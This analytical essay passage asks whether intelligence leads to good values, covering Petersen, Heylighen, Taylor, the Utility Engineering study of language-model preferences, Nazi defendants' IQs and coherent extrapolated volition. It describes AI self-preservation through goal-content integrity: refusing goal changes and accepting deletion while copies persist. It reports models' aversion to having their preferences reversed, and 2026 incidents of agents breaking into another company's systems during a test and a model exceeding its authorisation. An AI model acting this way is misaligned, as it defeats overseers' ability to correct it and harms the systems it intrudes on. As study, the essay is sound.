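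Any account of how an AI could learn a better final goal has to answer what Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. If the AI corrects its paperclip goal by some deeper standard, that standard was its real final goal all along. If it has no deeper standard, the change is arbitrary and it hasn't learned anything. Petersen answers that the AI can seek coherence, adjusting its beliefs and goals until they fit together and treating none of them as beyond revision. Coherence can rule out a goal that both demands and forbids clips shorter than 20 nanometres, but it is too formal to be a goal itself.

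Petersen doesn't think coherence alone would make an AI ethical, because he accepts the philosopher Allan Gibbard's point that even a Caligula could be thoroughly coherent. He therefore adds an argument about what makes something a single agent. His example is Hortense, Sharon Street's version of the man who doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday and has to hire thugs to drag her there. She seems less like one person with an odd preference than like two people in conflict. Petersen concludes that a coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves.

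Petersen argues that an AI that could copy itself would find no sharp line between a future self and a descendant. A shared goal would connect the whole series of agents. The AI designs its successors to pursue its own goals, so it must see that its predecessors, including the people who designed it, made it to pursue theirs. A paperclip maker that reasoned this way would realise that its designers wanted clips for holding paper, and would therefore keep them alive and leave them some paper.

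Petersen also considers a mad scientist who wants revenge on her first boss and builds an AI to turn him and everyone else into paperclips. According to Petersen, the AI would see that other people's goals had shaped hers, with no sharp line between her goals and theirs. It would end up looking for a goal that fitted with everybody's, and he thinks such reasoning plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

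The argument's weak step is from knowing where a goal came from to caring about whoever it came from. People who learn that natural selection shaped their desires don't start wanting as many descendants as possible. An AI could likewise know what its designers wanted, and what had shaped them, without wanting any of it. Two things can also differ without a sharp line between them, as day and night do. A sect's AI could count the founder and the believers as part of its thread and everyone else as outside it. Its goal would still be coherent, because leaving out the victims' wishes removes a conflict just as well as respecting them does.

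Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent. His argument needs six claims, five that he finds in Bostrom's work and one of his own. If they were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 82 per cent to give that result, since 0.82⁶ ≈ 0.30. A reader could therefore find every claim plausible and still expect the conclusion to be false.

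He also makes an exception for goals so simple that an AI would not have to learn them, such as making clips of one exact alloy, shape and size. Destroying a people is a goal that is easy to state but not simple in this sense. The Nazi government, for example, had to write rules about how many Jewish grandparents made someone a Jew. An AI with the same aim would have to learn whom its makers meant, which would give it a more exact list of victims but no reason to spare them.

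### Values as a guide to what is relevant

Francis Heylighen, who studies complex systems in Brussels, goes further than Railton or Petersen. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), he argues that orthogonality does not apply to language models at all. He begins with living things, in which knowledge and values evolved together because both helped organisms survive. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry. The psychologist Donald Campbell called mechanisms like taste "vicarious selectors" because they reject a bad action before natural selection can eliminate the animal. Heylighen thinks even eyesight depends on values, since it picks out food and danger and largely ignores the rest.

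Heylighen thinks any intelligent agent would need values as a filter, because no agent can consider everything. With about 30 possible moves per turn and about 60 turns per game, chess has 30⁶⁰ or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible games, more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms. This is his version of the frame problem, an old problem in AI of how a machine can find what is relevant without examining everything that might be. In his account, values solve it by marking a few possibilities as worth attention.

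On this account, language models picked up the filter from human writing along with the facts. A model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will choose words such as "morally wrong", because people usually write that. If someone asks it to design the most productive paperclip factory, it won't propose feeding people into the machines, even if it knows a technique that would work. Heylighen puts the probability of that suggestion at zero. He adds that AI has no evolved drive to dominate rivals, since developers and users select it for being useful.

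The frame problem shows that an agent needs guidance at each step, but not that the guidance has to come from decent values or from more than one goal. Chess programs beat every human player without examining 10⁸⁸ games. They learn to estimate how promising a position is and look further only at the better moves, and all this learning serves the single goal of winning. Heylighen would answer that the world is far more open than a chessboard. That is true, but people pursue terrible goals in the open world too. An experienced secret policeman, for example, is excellent at spotting what is relevant to persecuting people, and immediately notices a hidden radio or a nervous neighbour.

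Heylighen also doubts that an AI could set out to remove every obstacle to its goal, because the list of obstacles, among which he mentions termites, sunspots and nesting birds, would never end. But an AI wouldn't need a complete list to remove the most important obstacles, just as a burglar can disable an alarm without listing everything else that could stop him.

The likely continuation of a sentence also depends on what came before it. The sentence about killing innocent people would end differently in a speech by someone defending a massacre. Heylighen himself says that the training text contains a great variety of values, and that a model's answers can seem inconsistent from one prompt to the next. He regards this as healthy because competing values keep each other from going to extremes. But if the values in an answer depend on the context, someone who controls the context has a good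 deal of influence over them.

He is less optimistic about users. He writes that terrorists and criminals will ask AI for help, so developers must train models to refuse, though people may find ways around the training. He also notes that overly agreeable chatbots have reinforced some disturbed people's beliefs and made them more extreme. Even if he is right that AI will not become fanatical by itself, his argument is much less reassuring about human fanatics who use it.

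### Neither independent nor locked together

In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor proposes a position between the view that final goals are fully independent of intelligence (orthogonal to it) and the view that they converge to a point as intelligence increases. She calls the second view the "Diagonality Thesis", taking the image of a diagonal from the philosopher Nick Land. Her main criticism of it is that the mathematics of ideal reasoning does not fix an agent's utility function or its starting probabilities for claims no evidence could test, so two perfect reasoners could differ about both forever.

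Taylor doesn't think goals are fully independent of intelligence either. She sees the relation as oblique, meaning that goals depend partly on intelligence. In her view, a mind does not divide neatly into beliefs that improve as it gets smarter and values that stay the same. Some of what we call values is mixed up with how the mind represents the world, and changes as that representation improves.

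Suppose an AI wants to keep a race pure, and thinks of a race as a group with a shared inner essence. As it learns genetics, it finds nothing that matches this idea. Bostrom notes in passing that an agent in this position may translate its goal into its new picture of the world. The AI might redefine the race by ancestry or appearance, or decide that its goal had never meant anything. Learning would have forced a change in its goal, which we would not expect if we treated probabilities and utilities as separate. But the AI could not work out from genetics which change to make.

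*Orthogonality is Expensive*, a forum post about an argument by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, gives an engineering reason to expect an AI's goals and skills to mix to some extent. A navigation system that plans every route from scratch can handle any destination, but it has to do the work each time. A commuter who has driven to the same office for ten years gets there almost without thinking, but the habit doesn't help with going anywhere else. Keeping goals completely separate from skills requires similar extra work, and the post treats full separation as one end of a trade-off, not as the normal case.

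This makes it less likely that developers could easily give a finished AI a new goal. But it isn't evidence that the mixing of goals and skills favours kindness. If an AI had learned its skills while helping to persecute people, that purpose might be spread through thousands of habits, and the AI would be harder to reform than one whose goal was stored in one place.

### Why an agent would keep its goals

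An AI may reach a point where it has reason to protect whatever values it has acquired while learning. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to them. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity.

Goal-content integrity, an AI's tendency to protect its final goal from change, applies to harmful goals as well as good ones. Suppose an AI's final goal is to cure disease, and it expects to cure a million patients if nobody interferes. Its engineers offer to make it care about winning chess tournaments instead. It would be perfectly content after the change, but it would cure almost nobody. Because it judges the offer by the goal it has now, it refuses. An AI that wants to destroy a people would refuse an offer to make it compassionate for the same reason, since more of those people would survive.

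For software, Bostrom thinks this motive is in a sense more basic than survival. A program can copy itself or move to another machine, so its goals need not depend on any particular version of it surviving. An extremist AI might let its owners delete it if it was confident that a copy elsewhere would keep pursuing its goals.

Bostrom lists several situations in which an agent might deliberately change its final goals. If others can see what it wants and will only make deals with agents they trust, it may gain by actually coming to value keeping its word and letting them check that it does. It could also want to satisfy or frustrate others' wishes about its goals. It might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion. And if part of a goal takes up a lot of memory and is unlikely ever to matter, the agent may delete it. Bostrom adds in a footnote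 that some agents might adopt a generous goal because doing so would be evidence that similar agents elsewhere were doing the same.

None of Bostrom's exceptions favours good values in general. Some could make an extremist AI less dangerous. If it faced stronger rivals, for example, it might sincerely commit to a truce. Others could make it more dangerous, since a movement might prize devotion so highly that its AI rewrote itself to care about nothing but the cause.

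People let their values change more easily. Bostrom's example is someone who decides to have a child, expecting to love the child for its own sake, though she may not like children now. He suggests that we often let our values drift because we don't know exactly what they are. An AI with vague or conflicting goals might also let them change, because it would have no settled standard for judging a proposed change. Goal-content integrity should therefore matter more as an AI's preferences become more consistent. Researchers have tried to measure whether AI preferences are becoming more consistent.

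### Measuring what language models prefer

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked whether language models have anything like the utility functions of decision theory. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed each model two outcomes at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They tested 18 open models, whose weights anyone can download, and 5 proprietary ones. For most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the options.

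They then fitted a statistical model to the answers, in which each outcome's utility varies around an average μ with variance σ². The probability that a language model prefers x to y is Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)), where Φ turns the gap between the averages into a probability. If the averages are equal, the probability is 0.5. If the gap is 1 and the variances add up to 1, it is about 0.84. A language model's preferences are coherent when a single set of averages predicts nearly all of its choices.

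Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more coherent preferences. They measured capability by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. The probability that a model preferred x to y and y to z, but z to x, fell below 1 per cent in the largest models. More capable models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with their highest measured utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

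Coherent preferences are not necessarily good, since their exact opposites would be just as coherent. But Mazeika and colleagues also found that the more capable two models were, the more similar their utilities tended to be, even when different companies had made them. They treated each model's utilities as a list of numbers and compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists rise and fall in proportion and near 0 when they are unrelated.

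Some of the preferences the models shared were reassuring. Mazeika and colleagues scored outcomes by how much power they would give an AI and whether the AI would have to use force. Larger models tended to dislike outcomes that gave them coercive power, the opposite of a taste for domination, although some capable models did not share this dislike.

A less comforting result came from describing to models futures in which their preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models were more averse to reversals of their strongest preferences, which is roughly what we would expect from goal-content integrity. The test measured only aversion to described futures, and Mazeika and colleagues say it does not show that present models actively resist changes to their values.

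They also calculated how many lives from one group a model would trade for one life from another. By their estimate, OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and ten Christian lives for one atheist life. If asked directly, it might deny preferring one nationality to another. Many extremist creeds rank lives by nationality or religion, so the finding would be alarming if the method could support it.

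### What forced choices can and cannot show

Calculating exchange rates can turn a small difference into a huge one. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve U(N) = a ln(N) + b to a model's utility for N lives of each kind. Suppose the curves for two nationalities have the same slope a, but one is higher by 0.46, on a scale where utilities run from about −3 to 3. If a is 1, one life on the higher curve is worth about 1.6 lives on the lower. If a is 0.2, it is worth about ten. If a model's utilities change little with the number of lives, as people's concern often does in large disasters, its curve will be flat, and a slight preference for one group will look like contempt for the other.

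The question format adds to the problem because the model cannot answer that all lives are equal. When GPT-4o had no strong preference, it often chose "A" whichever outcome had that label, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". Mazeika and colleagues treat this as a way of expressing indifference, and average the answers from both orders so that it counts as a tie. In support, they show that the averaged answers fit a utility function much better. But a weak model might also keep choosing "A" because it has not understood the question, so part of the rise in coherence could come from better reading comprehension.

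The preferences are at least fairly stable. Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options and placed the questions within long software tasks. GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o-mini, gave similar rankings each time, so the answers are hard to dismiss as noise. But nearly all of the evidence is what models said they would prefer, and a model can also describe an imaginary character's tastes consistently.

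To compare models with American politicians, the researchers had one model, Llama 3.3 70B, answer as each politician. Its answers as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with its answers as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with its answers as Donald Trump. Changing the instruction about whom to imitate produced very different preferences, even though the model's abilities stayed the same.

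### Shared intelligence or shared text

Capable models may agree because intelligence leads to the same values, or because they learned from the same writing. The first explanation would give us some reason to expect a superintelligence to agree with them. If the second is right, a superintelligence that learned from something else might not. Mazeika and colleagues suspect the second, because developers pretrain their models on overlapping text.

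Post-training probably contributes as well. All the models on their list were chat models, and the companies that make them want similar assistants, polite and careful to avoid offence. When the researchers asked the models about 150 proposals for American policy, most clustered together politically, which the researchers link to earlier reports of a left-leaning bias. Intelligence alone seems unlikely to explain why the models would share opinions on subjects such as American health care.

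Shared text alone does not explain why similarity grew with capability, since smaller models also learn from large amounts of common text. Larger models may learn it better. Two good students of the same teacher will tend to agree, whether or not the teacher was right, while a good student and a poor one will give different answers. On this explanation, intelligence helps make the models' values more similar, but the text determines what those values are.

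Some of the convergence may also come from the measurement. Random error makes two lists look less alike than they are. If the true correlation between two models' preferences is 0.9 but half of the variation in each list is error, the measured correlation will be about 0.45. If only 5 per cent of the variation is error, it will be about 0.86. Smaller models answered less consistently, so they could have seemed less similar even if their underlying preferences were just as close. The choice of outcomes matters too. Almost any reader would rank $500,000 above $10 and put the asteroid near the bottom, so models could agree about much of the list without agreeing on the questions that divide fanatics from everyone else.

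A better test would compare equally capable models that had learned from very different writing. Mazeika and colleagues did something related by changing one model's preferences through further training. They had a larger model play American citizens, with backgrounds drawn from census data, and vote on the same kind of choices. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the votes. On questions not used in the training, its agreement with the majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. In open questions, it still chose its own highest-ranked option nearly as often as before, 30.0 per cent of the time against 36.6. The training moved the model's preferences toward a chosen target without any large increase in intelligence, and the researchers could have used a different group's votes as the target.

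### Capability and conduct in 2026

Events in 2026 offer some evidence about what far more capable models do, rather than what they say they prefer. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged in its *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) that the main motive seemed to be to understand how the test's scoring worked. In September, Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

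Neither case suggests hatred of any group. The apparent motive in July was closer to that of the game-playing programs that circle for points than to extremist ideology. But the behaviour is hard to reconcile with Heylighen's expectation that a language model will choose only steps that ordinary human values would approve. A hacking test makes hacking a natural thing to attempt, which may partly explain the behaviour, and two cases can't establish a trend. They still show that models with a very good knowledge of what people consider acceptable can go beyond it for something as trivial as a score.

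## What human extremists show about intelligence, knowledge and values

Intelligent people held terrible values long before machines existed. We can see from their history whether intelligence and learning have been enough to keep people away from extremism, but not what a superintelligence would want.

At Nuremberg in 1945, the American prison psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave the leading Nazi defendants a German version of the Wechsler-Bellevue, then one of the most widely used intelligence tests. Famous Trials, a UMKC School of Law website, lists all 21 scores. Hjalmar Schacht, who had run the central bank, scored 143. Arthur Seyss-Inquart, who ruled the occupied Netherlands, scored 141, and Hermann Göring scored 138. Julius Streicher, who edited the antisemitic newspaper *Der Stürmer*, had the lowest score, 106. The average was 128. According to The Vintage News (2016), a score of 128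 or higher counted as "very superior", a band that held about 2.2 per cent of the population. Twelve of the 21 defendants scored in that band.

People who rise to run a ministry or a navy tend to be clever under any regime, so the scores don't show that Nazism attracted intelligent people. The tribunal acquitted three of the men, including Schacht, though the other 18 still averaged almost 127. A more serious problem is that some of them may have served a cause without sharing its values. Göring said he had joined the party because it was revolutionary, "not because of the ideological stuff". He was on trial for his life and had a strong reason to say so, but if he was telling the truth, his case is closer to misuse than to adoption of extremist values. That explanation is less plausible for Alfred Rosenberg, the party's chief ideologist, who scored 127, or for Hans Frank, who scored 130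 and wrote in his diary as governor of occupied Poland that the Jews must be eliminated.

Madness doesn't explain even the crudest extremists. The International Military Tribunal's *Report of Examination of Defendant Streicher* (1945) records the psychiatrists' unanimous opinion that he was sane.

Education didn't protect people from extremism any better. In January 1942, fifteen senior officials met in a villa on Lake Wannsee, in Berlin, to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews. Jasch and Kreutzmüller, in *The Participants*, count ten who had been to university and eight who held doctorates, though they note that a doctorate in law or philosophy was considerably easier to get in the 1920s than it is now. Many of the fifteen first turned to radical politics in student fraternities or in the Freikorps, private armies formed after the First World War. Others, such as Reinhard Heydrich, joined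 the SS after failing to make a career elsewhere and became radical only after joining. The people around these men seem to have influenced their politics more than their studies did.

The same pattern appears outside Germany. The economists Alan Krueger and Jitka Malečková compared 129 Hezbollah fighters who died between 1982 and 1994 with Lebanese people of similar age. Of the fighters whose schooling they could trace, 47 per cent had at least some secondary education, against 38 per cent of the population. After they adjusted for age and region, the gap was smaller and could have been due to chance. They also examined a December 2001 poll in the West Bank and Gaza, where support for armed attacks on Israeli targets rose from 72 per cent among people who could not read to 86 per cent among those with secondary schooling. Those targets included soldiers, so not every supporter held extremist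 values as this report defines them. Krueger and Malečková tentatively concluded that education has little direct connection with terrorism. They suggest that where terrorists are better educated than their neighbours, it is partly because educated people are more active in all kinds of politics and partly because terrorist organisations prefer capable recruits.

The subject people study seems to matter more than how long they study. In *Engineers of Jihad*, Gambetta and Hertog found far more engineers among Islamist radicals than expected. For an earlier article, they had listed 404 members of violent Islamist groups in the Muslim world and learned what 178 of them had studied at university. Engineers made up 44 per cent of the 178, but only about 18 per cent of male students in the same countries. The book uses larger lists, which Maclean's, in *Why do so many jihadis have engineering degrees?*,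 puts at nearly 500 people in Muslim countries and 344 in the West.

To explain why so many extremists were engineers, Gambetta and Hertog point to a preference for order and hierarchy, together with the poor prospects that graduates faced in many Muslim countries. They found no sign that terrorist groups recruited engineers for technical skills such as bomb-making. Hamas, for example, had many engineers in management.

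Gambetta and Hertog found that engineers were almost absent from violent left-wing groups, where students of the humanities and social sciences were prominent. Those students had presumably read a good deal of history and moral argument, and some of them still became terrorists. This is a reason to doubt that engineers go wrong because they know too little about people. An AI that had read all of that material would know more than those students did, but we can't assume that the reading would make it safe.

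### Intelligence, crime and prejudice

However, *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?* found that Swedish men who scored higher on intelligence tests when called up for military service between 1980 and 1993 were less likely to have a conviction for violent crime by 2009. The link was weaker, but still present, when brothers were compared with each other rather than with unrelated men, which suggests that something brothers share, such as genes or a home, accounts for part of it.

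Such findings don't show that intelligence improves values, although critics of the orthogonality thesis sometimes cite them as evidence that it does. Someone can avoid violent crime without caring about other people. An intelligent person may have a good job to lose, find legal ways to get what they want, or avoid getting caught. Conviction counts also leave out violence the state approves of. The officials at Wannsee were carrying out government policy, and several of them would have had clean records in a Swedish-style register of German convictions in 1942.

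Older research on prejudice also links lower cognitive ability to more negative views of other groups. One explanation is that restraining one's own prejudices takes mental effort. But researchers often asked about a narrow range of groups. *Studying a Heterogeneous Array of Target Groups Can Help Us Understand Prejudice* explains that a group's characteristics can cancel or even reverse the relation between a trait and prejudice against that group. For example, conservatives seem more prejudiced than liberals until the survey includes groups that liberals dislike.

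Mark Brandt and Jarret Crawford found something similar for intelligence in 2016. Americans with lower scores on a short vocabulary test felt less warmly toward unconventional groups and groups that people don't choose to belong to, such as ethnic minorities. Those with higher scores felt less warmly toward conventional groups that people choose to belong to, such as Christian fundamentalists. More recently, *Cognitive ability, but not cognitive reflection, predicts expressing greater political animosity and favouritism* found that people with higher cognitive ability expressed more hostility toward their political opponents. Cognitive reflection, the habit of checking a first answer before accepting it, did not predict greater hostility.

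These studies suggest that intelligence changes whom people dislike as well as how much. They don't show that intelligent people are as hateful as anyone else, because disliking a political party is much less extreme than wanting to destroy a people, and disliking people for beliefs they chose is arguably less bad than disliking them for their ancestry.

A superintelligence would also know a great deal about ethics, and philosophers have studied whether such knowledge makes people behave better. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed American professors about matters such as eating meat, voting, giving to charity and answering students' emails, and checked some of the replies against the professors' actual behaviour. Sixty per cent of the ethicists thought it wrong to eat the meat of mammals regularly, against 19 per cent of professors outside philosophy. But the ethicists were not detectably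 less likely to have eaten some at their last evening meal. Across the whole survey, they behaved about as well as the other professors.

A repeat of the survey in German-speaking countries produced much the same result, except that the ethicists there did eat less meat. Schwitzgebel and two colleagues later found that after students took a class on the ethics of eating meat, the share of their campus food purchases that contained meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent, while it didn't change among students who had discussed charity instead. So moral argument can change behaviour a little, at least among people who already care about animal suffering, but professional expertise in it seems to change behaviour very little.

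### What carries over to a machine

Humans of every level of intelligence have roughly the same kind of brain. Nearly all of them were looked after as children and need other people's goodwill. If cleverer people behave better, it may be because they see more quickly what they could lose by behaving badly. A machine that nobody could punish would not have that reason to behave well. Training resembles upbringing in one way, since developers penalise a model for hateful answers, but a developer who liked hateful answers could reward them.

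The studies also cover a narrow range of intelligence. Crashes become rarer with age among drivers between 18 and 50, but extending that trend to older drivers would wrongly predict that ninety-year-olds are the safest. We have even less reason to extend a trend among Swedish conscripts to a system far more intelligent than any human.

Counterexamples carry over to AI better. Seyss-Inquart disproves the claim that intelligence or learning guarantees decent values, even though most people with his IQ of 141 were harmless. An optimist can reply that a superintelligence would be far above 141 and that values improve only at some level no human has reached. Nothing in human history can refute or support that reply, whether the evidence is the Nuremberg defendants or clever people who are kind.

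The same differences should also make us careful about inferring that an AI would be drawn to extremism as humans sometimes are. People become extremists partly because they feel humiliated, want to belong or are afraid of their comrades, and an AI might feel none of this. The record shows only that intelligence doesn't prevent extremism in humans.

### Would the hatred survive the facts?

No real extremist has ever had all the facts and unlimited time to think them over calmly. Perhaps Frank or Rosenberg would have given up his hatred under those conditions. The philosopher Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to all the relevant information. A hatred that rests entirely on a false belief, like the belief that Jews had poisoned the wells, should fail this test.

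It is often hard to tell whether a person's hatred came from a belief or led to it. One clue is what the person does when the belief fails. In his cell at Nuremberg, Rosenberg said that he had never called the Jews inferior or even maintained that they were a race; he had merely seen that mixing different cultures didn't work. Yet he had set out the Nazi philosophy in *The Myth of the Twentieth Century*, and he may have said this only to avoid execution. If he meant it, though, he had dropped the theory of race and still thought that the Jews should have lived elsewhere.

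New facts affected the defendants very differently. Hans Fritzsche, a popular radio commentator for the propaganda ministry, said after watching film of the atrocities that he felt he was drowning in filth. A few days before the trial opened, Streicher still called himself the only person in the world who had clearly seen the Jewish menace as a historical problem.

Derek Black is a more hopeful case. Black's father founded Stormfront, the first big white nationalist website, and Black was helping to lead the movement before going to college in Florida. When other students found out, one of them, an Orthodox Jew, began inviting Black to Friday night dinners. Another spent many hours going through the research on race, crime and intelligence that Black relied on and explaining what was wrong with it. In 2013 Black publicly renounced white nationalism. Both the facts and the friendships mattered,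 and Black might never have listened to a stranger with the same statistics. We can't infer that the statistics alone would have changed Black's mind, which is what we would need to know to apply this case to an AI without such friendships.

### Hare's fanatic and the coherent Caligula

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare thought that ordinary moral language gives us a way to argue with a Nazi. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), he held that anyone who sincerely says "ought" must want people to act on that judgement and must apply it to every case with the same general features, even if the people involved trade places. So a Nazi who says that Jews ought to die must also accept that he ought to die if he turns out to be a Jew.

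Hare suggests showing a Nazi forged documents that seem to prove his real parents and his wife's were Jewish, then asking whether he now wants us to send his family to Buchenwald. Hare expected that most Nazis would find they couldn't say yes. Having admitted this, they could not go back to their old view when we told them the documents were forged, because nothing they thought morally relevant would have changed except who was going to suffer.

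Something like Hare's experiment happened to Csanád Szegedi, a leading politician in the Hungarian far-right party Jobbik, who discovered that his grandmother was a Jewish survivor of Auschwitz. He left the party in 2012 and later became an observant Jew. Dan Burros, an organiser for the American Nazi Party and then the Ku Klux Klan, had known all along that his parents were Jewish. He shot himself in 1965, on the day *The New York Times* revealed it.

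Hare accepted that a few people would sincerely say yes. He called such a person a fanatic, someone who cares more about an ideal than about anybody's interests, including his own. The fanatic makes no logical mistake and isn't ignorant of any fact, so in 1963 Hare had no further argument to offer him and could only point out that there were very few fanatics.

Hare tried to strengthen his argument in *Moral Thinking* (1981). He argued that I can't fully know what a victim's suffering is like unless I want, as strongly as she does, not to suffer like that if I were in her place. A fanatic who knew all the facts would therefore have to weigh his ideal against the combined wishes of everyone it would hurt. If a million people each want to live as much as he wants them dead, their wishes outweigh his by a million to one. He would need a desire of superhuman strength to still insist on his ideal,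 and Hare was sure that nobody has one.

Neither version of the argument offers much reassurance about a fanatical AI. The forged documents work on a Nazi because he fears for himself and loves his wife, but an AI might not care what happened to it. Hare's later argument assumes that anyone who understands another person's pain will have a matching wish, which is similar to the assumption that fails for the amoralist. Even if we grant Hare's assumption, "nobody wants anything that badly" is a fact about human beings, and an AI's desire might be far stronger.

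Hare's fanatic has an ideal, whereas the coherent Caligula of Gibbard and Street has all the facts and wants only to make other people suffer. Someone who believes in objective moral truths can say that Caligula has made a terrible mistake. Street doesn't believe in them, and in a 2009 paper, *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, she accepts that Caligula, given what he values, has most reason to go on torturing people.

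Street thinks we recoil from her view partly because we picture the wrong person. We imagine the Roman emperor Caligula, who had sisters and favourites and presumably wanted people to admire him, and we rightly suspect that he would find something to regret if he thought for long enough. A fully coherent Caligula would have none of these ties or desires, and would resemble a visitor from another planet more than any human being. Street would still be willing to lock him up, because our reasons for stopping him come from what we value and don't depend on his agreeing with them.

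This gives some reason for hope about human extremists, most of whom love somebody and have values that conflict with their cause. But Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to be much like Street's visitor from another planet.

### An AI that asks what we would want

Some proposals for making AI safe depend on what human values would become under reflection. The best known is coherent extrapolated volition. Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that a superintelligence should do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is actually in box B, so an AI that does what Fred would want if he knew more gives him box B.

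"Extrapolated" means working out what people would want under better conditions. "Coherent" means that the AI acts only where those wishes agree, or at least don't conflict. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to need less agreement to refrain from an action than to take it. Where people would still disagree after thinking everything over, it should mostly leave the matter to them.

He wanted to include everyone alive, extremists too. Leaving people out would invite everybody to fight over who counts. The developers would also have to decide who was an extremist, and a Nazi developer would leave out the Jews. British ministers and their critics could not agree on who was an extremist even for the purpose of giving out grants. And if extremists are mostly mistaken about the facts, including them should do no harm, because the extrapolation would correct their mistakes. A jihadist could even support the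 plan, since he is confident that people who knew more would agree with him.

If extremists kept their hatreds after ideal reflection, they would still be in a minority, and the wishes of their intended victims would cancel theirs. That works for a small sect but less well for a hatred that most people share, since a despised minority of one per cent can't outvote the rest. The rule that makes blocking easy would give such a minority some protection. But fanatics could use it too, for example to stop the AI from protecting the people they hate, and if one person in a hundred remained a fanatic, there would be about 80 million of them.

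The phrase "the people we wished we were" raises a further difficulty, because many extremists wish they were more extreme. In a speech at Posen in 1943, Heinrich Himmler praised SS men for having seen hundreds of corpses lying side by side and stayed "decent", and said this had made them hard. An SS man who still felt pity might have seen it as a weakness and wished to be rid of it. If the AI improved him by his own standards, it would remove his pity, which was the best thing about him. If it used some other standard, someone would have to choose that standard, and the AI would then depend on its developers' values after all.

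Yudkowsky himself has since written that a plan of this kind is far too complicated for humanity to get right on its first try. It still matters as an ideal, because people who ask for AI to be "aligned with human values" usually mean something like it. They assume there would be one set of values to find.

### Would human hearts agree?

In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith questions that assumption using the arguments that Yudkowsky applies to machines. Yudkowsky holds that human value is fragile. If an AI had nearly all of our values but lacked our dislike of boredom, it might fill the universe with one perfect experience, repeated forever. The general worry is that two standards can give the same answers in ordinary cases but completely different ones when something very powerful pursues one of them to its limit.

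Carlsmith points out that this argument isn't specific to machines. Some of his friends wouldn't mind a universe of repeated bliss. If they still thought so after reflection, then by Yudkowsky's standard their values would ruin the future about as thoroughly as a paperclip-maximizing AI would. People who agree on almost all questions today might want incompatible things if they had power over everything. For example, a classical utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, and a negative utilitarian, who wants only to end suffering, will both give to the same hospital. But with unlimited power, the first would fill the universe with bliss, while the second might prefer it empty.

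The case for agreement is that humans have similar bodies, genes and ways of thinking, and much of their upbringing is alike. Their selfish wishes may also be satisfied at some point, since a person can use only so many houses, and generous wishes could then decide what happens to everything else. Carlsmith doesn't rule this out, but calls it a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". Against it, he cites Yudkowsky's reason for expecting an AI's values to drift, that contact with reality corrects false beliefs but not bad goals, which applies to people too. Humans start closer to one another than to an AI, but nobody has shown how close they need to be to end up agreeing.

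I think Carlsmith is right that no one has justified assuming that humans would agree, though his examples come from moral philosophy, where people's work involves taking principles to extremes. It is less clear that the values of a nurse and a bus driver would diverge as much. Carlsmith thinks a great many people would do far better than a paperclip maximiser if they came to rule the universe. He also mentions Stalin, but an argument that humans would mostly agree allows for exceptions.

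Carlsmith concludes from this that people can live together without sharing exactly the same values partly because nobody has enough power to impose theirs. We therefore seldom learn what our neighbours would do with absolute power. On this view, much of the danger from AI is that one agent might escape all such checks, which should worry us whoever the agent is. He adds that a balance of power is not enough, because a world divided among several powers that are all indifferent to us might have no place for us, so agents with decent values need to hold some of the power.

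One commenter on the essay accepts that conclusion but doubts that adding powerful agents with different values must make things worse for us. He argues that every new generation has different values from ours, and that we are not obviously worse off for having eight billion such people instead of 800 million. He makes an exception for AIs that are warlike, that stand outside our culture or that form a natural coalition against humans. An AI with extremist values could easily be warlike, though it might belong entirely to our culture.

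## What extremist text in the training data does to a language model

An agent whose goals are already fixed can read *Mein Kampf* and learn what Hitler wanted and how he argued for it. It treats the book as evidence about the world, so it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and its goals stay the same. A language model in training has no settled goals yet. Training on the book teaches the model about Hitler by adjusting the same weights that will later produce its own behaviour.

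At each step of pretraining, the network assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The training algorithm then calculates a loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 4.6 when p is 0.01 and about 0.7 when p is 0.5. The algorithm moves the weights a little in the direction that reduces the loss: θ ← θ − η∇L, where θ is all the weights, ∇L is how steeply the loss changes with each weight, and η is the step size. The relief officer's table kept her probabilities and utilities separate, but this formula has only one set of weights, so a single update can change both what a model knows and what it tends to do.

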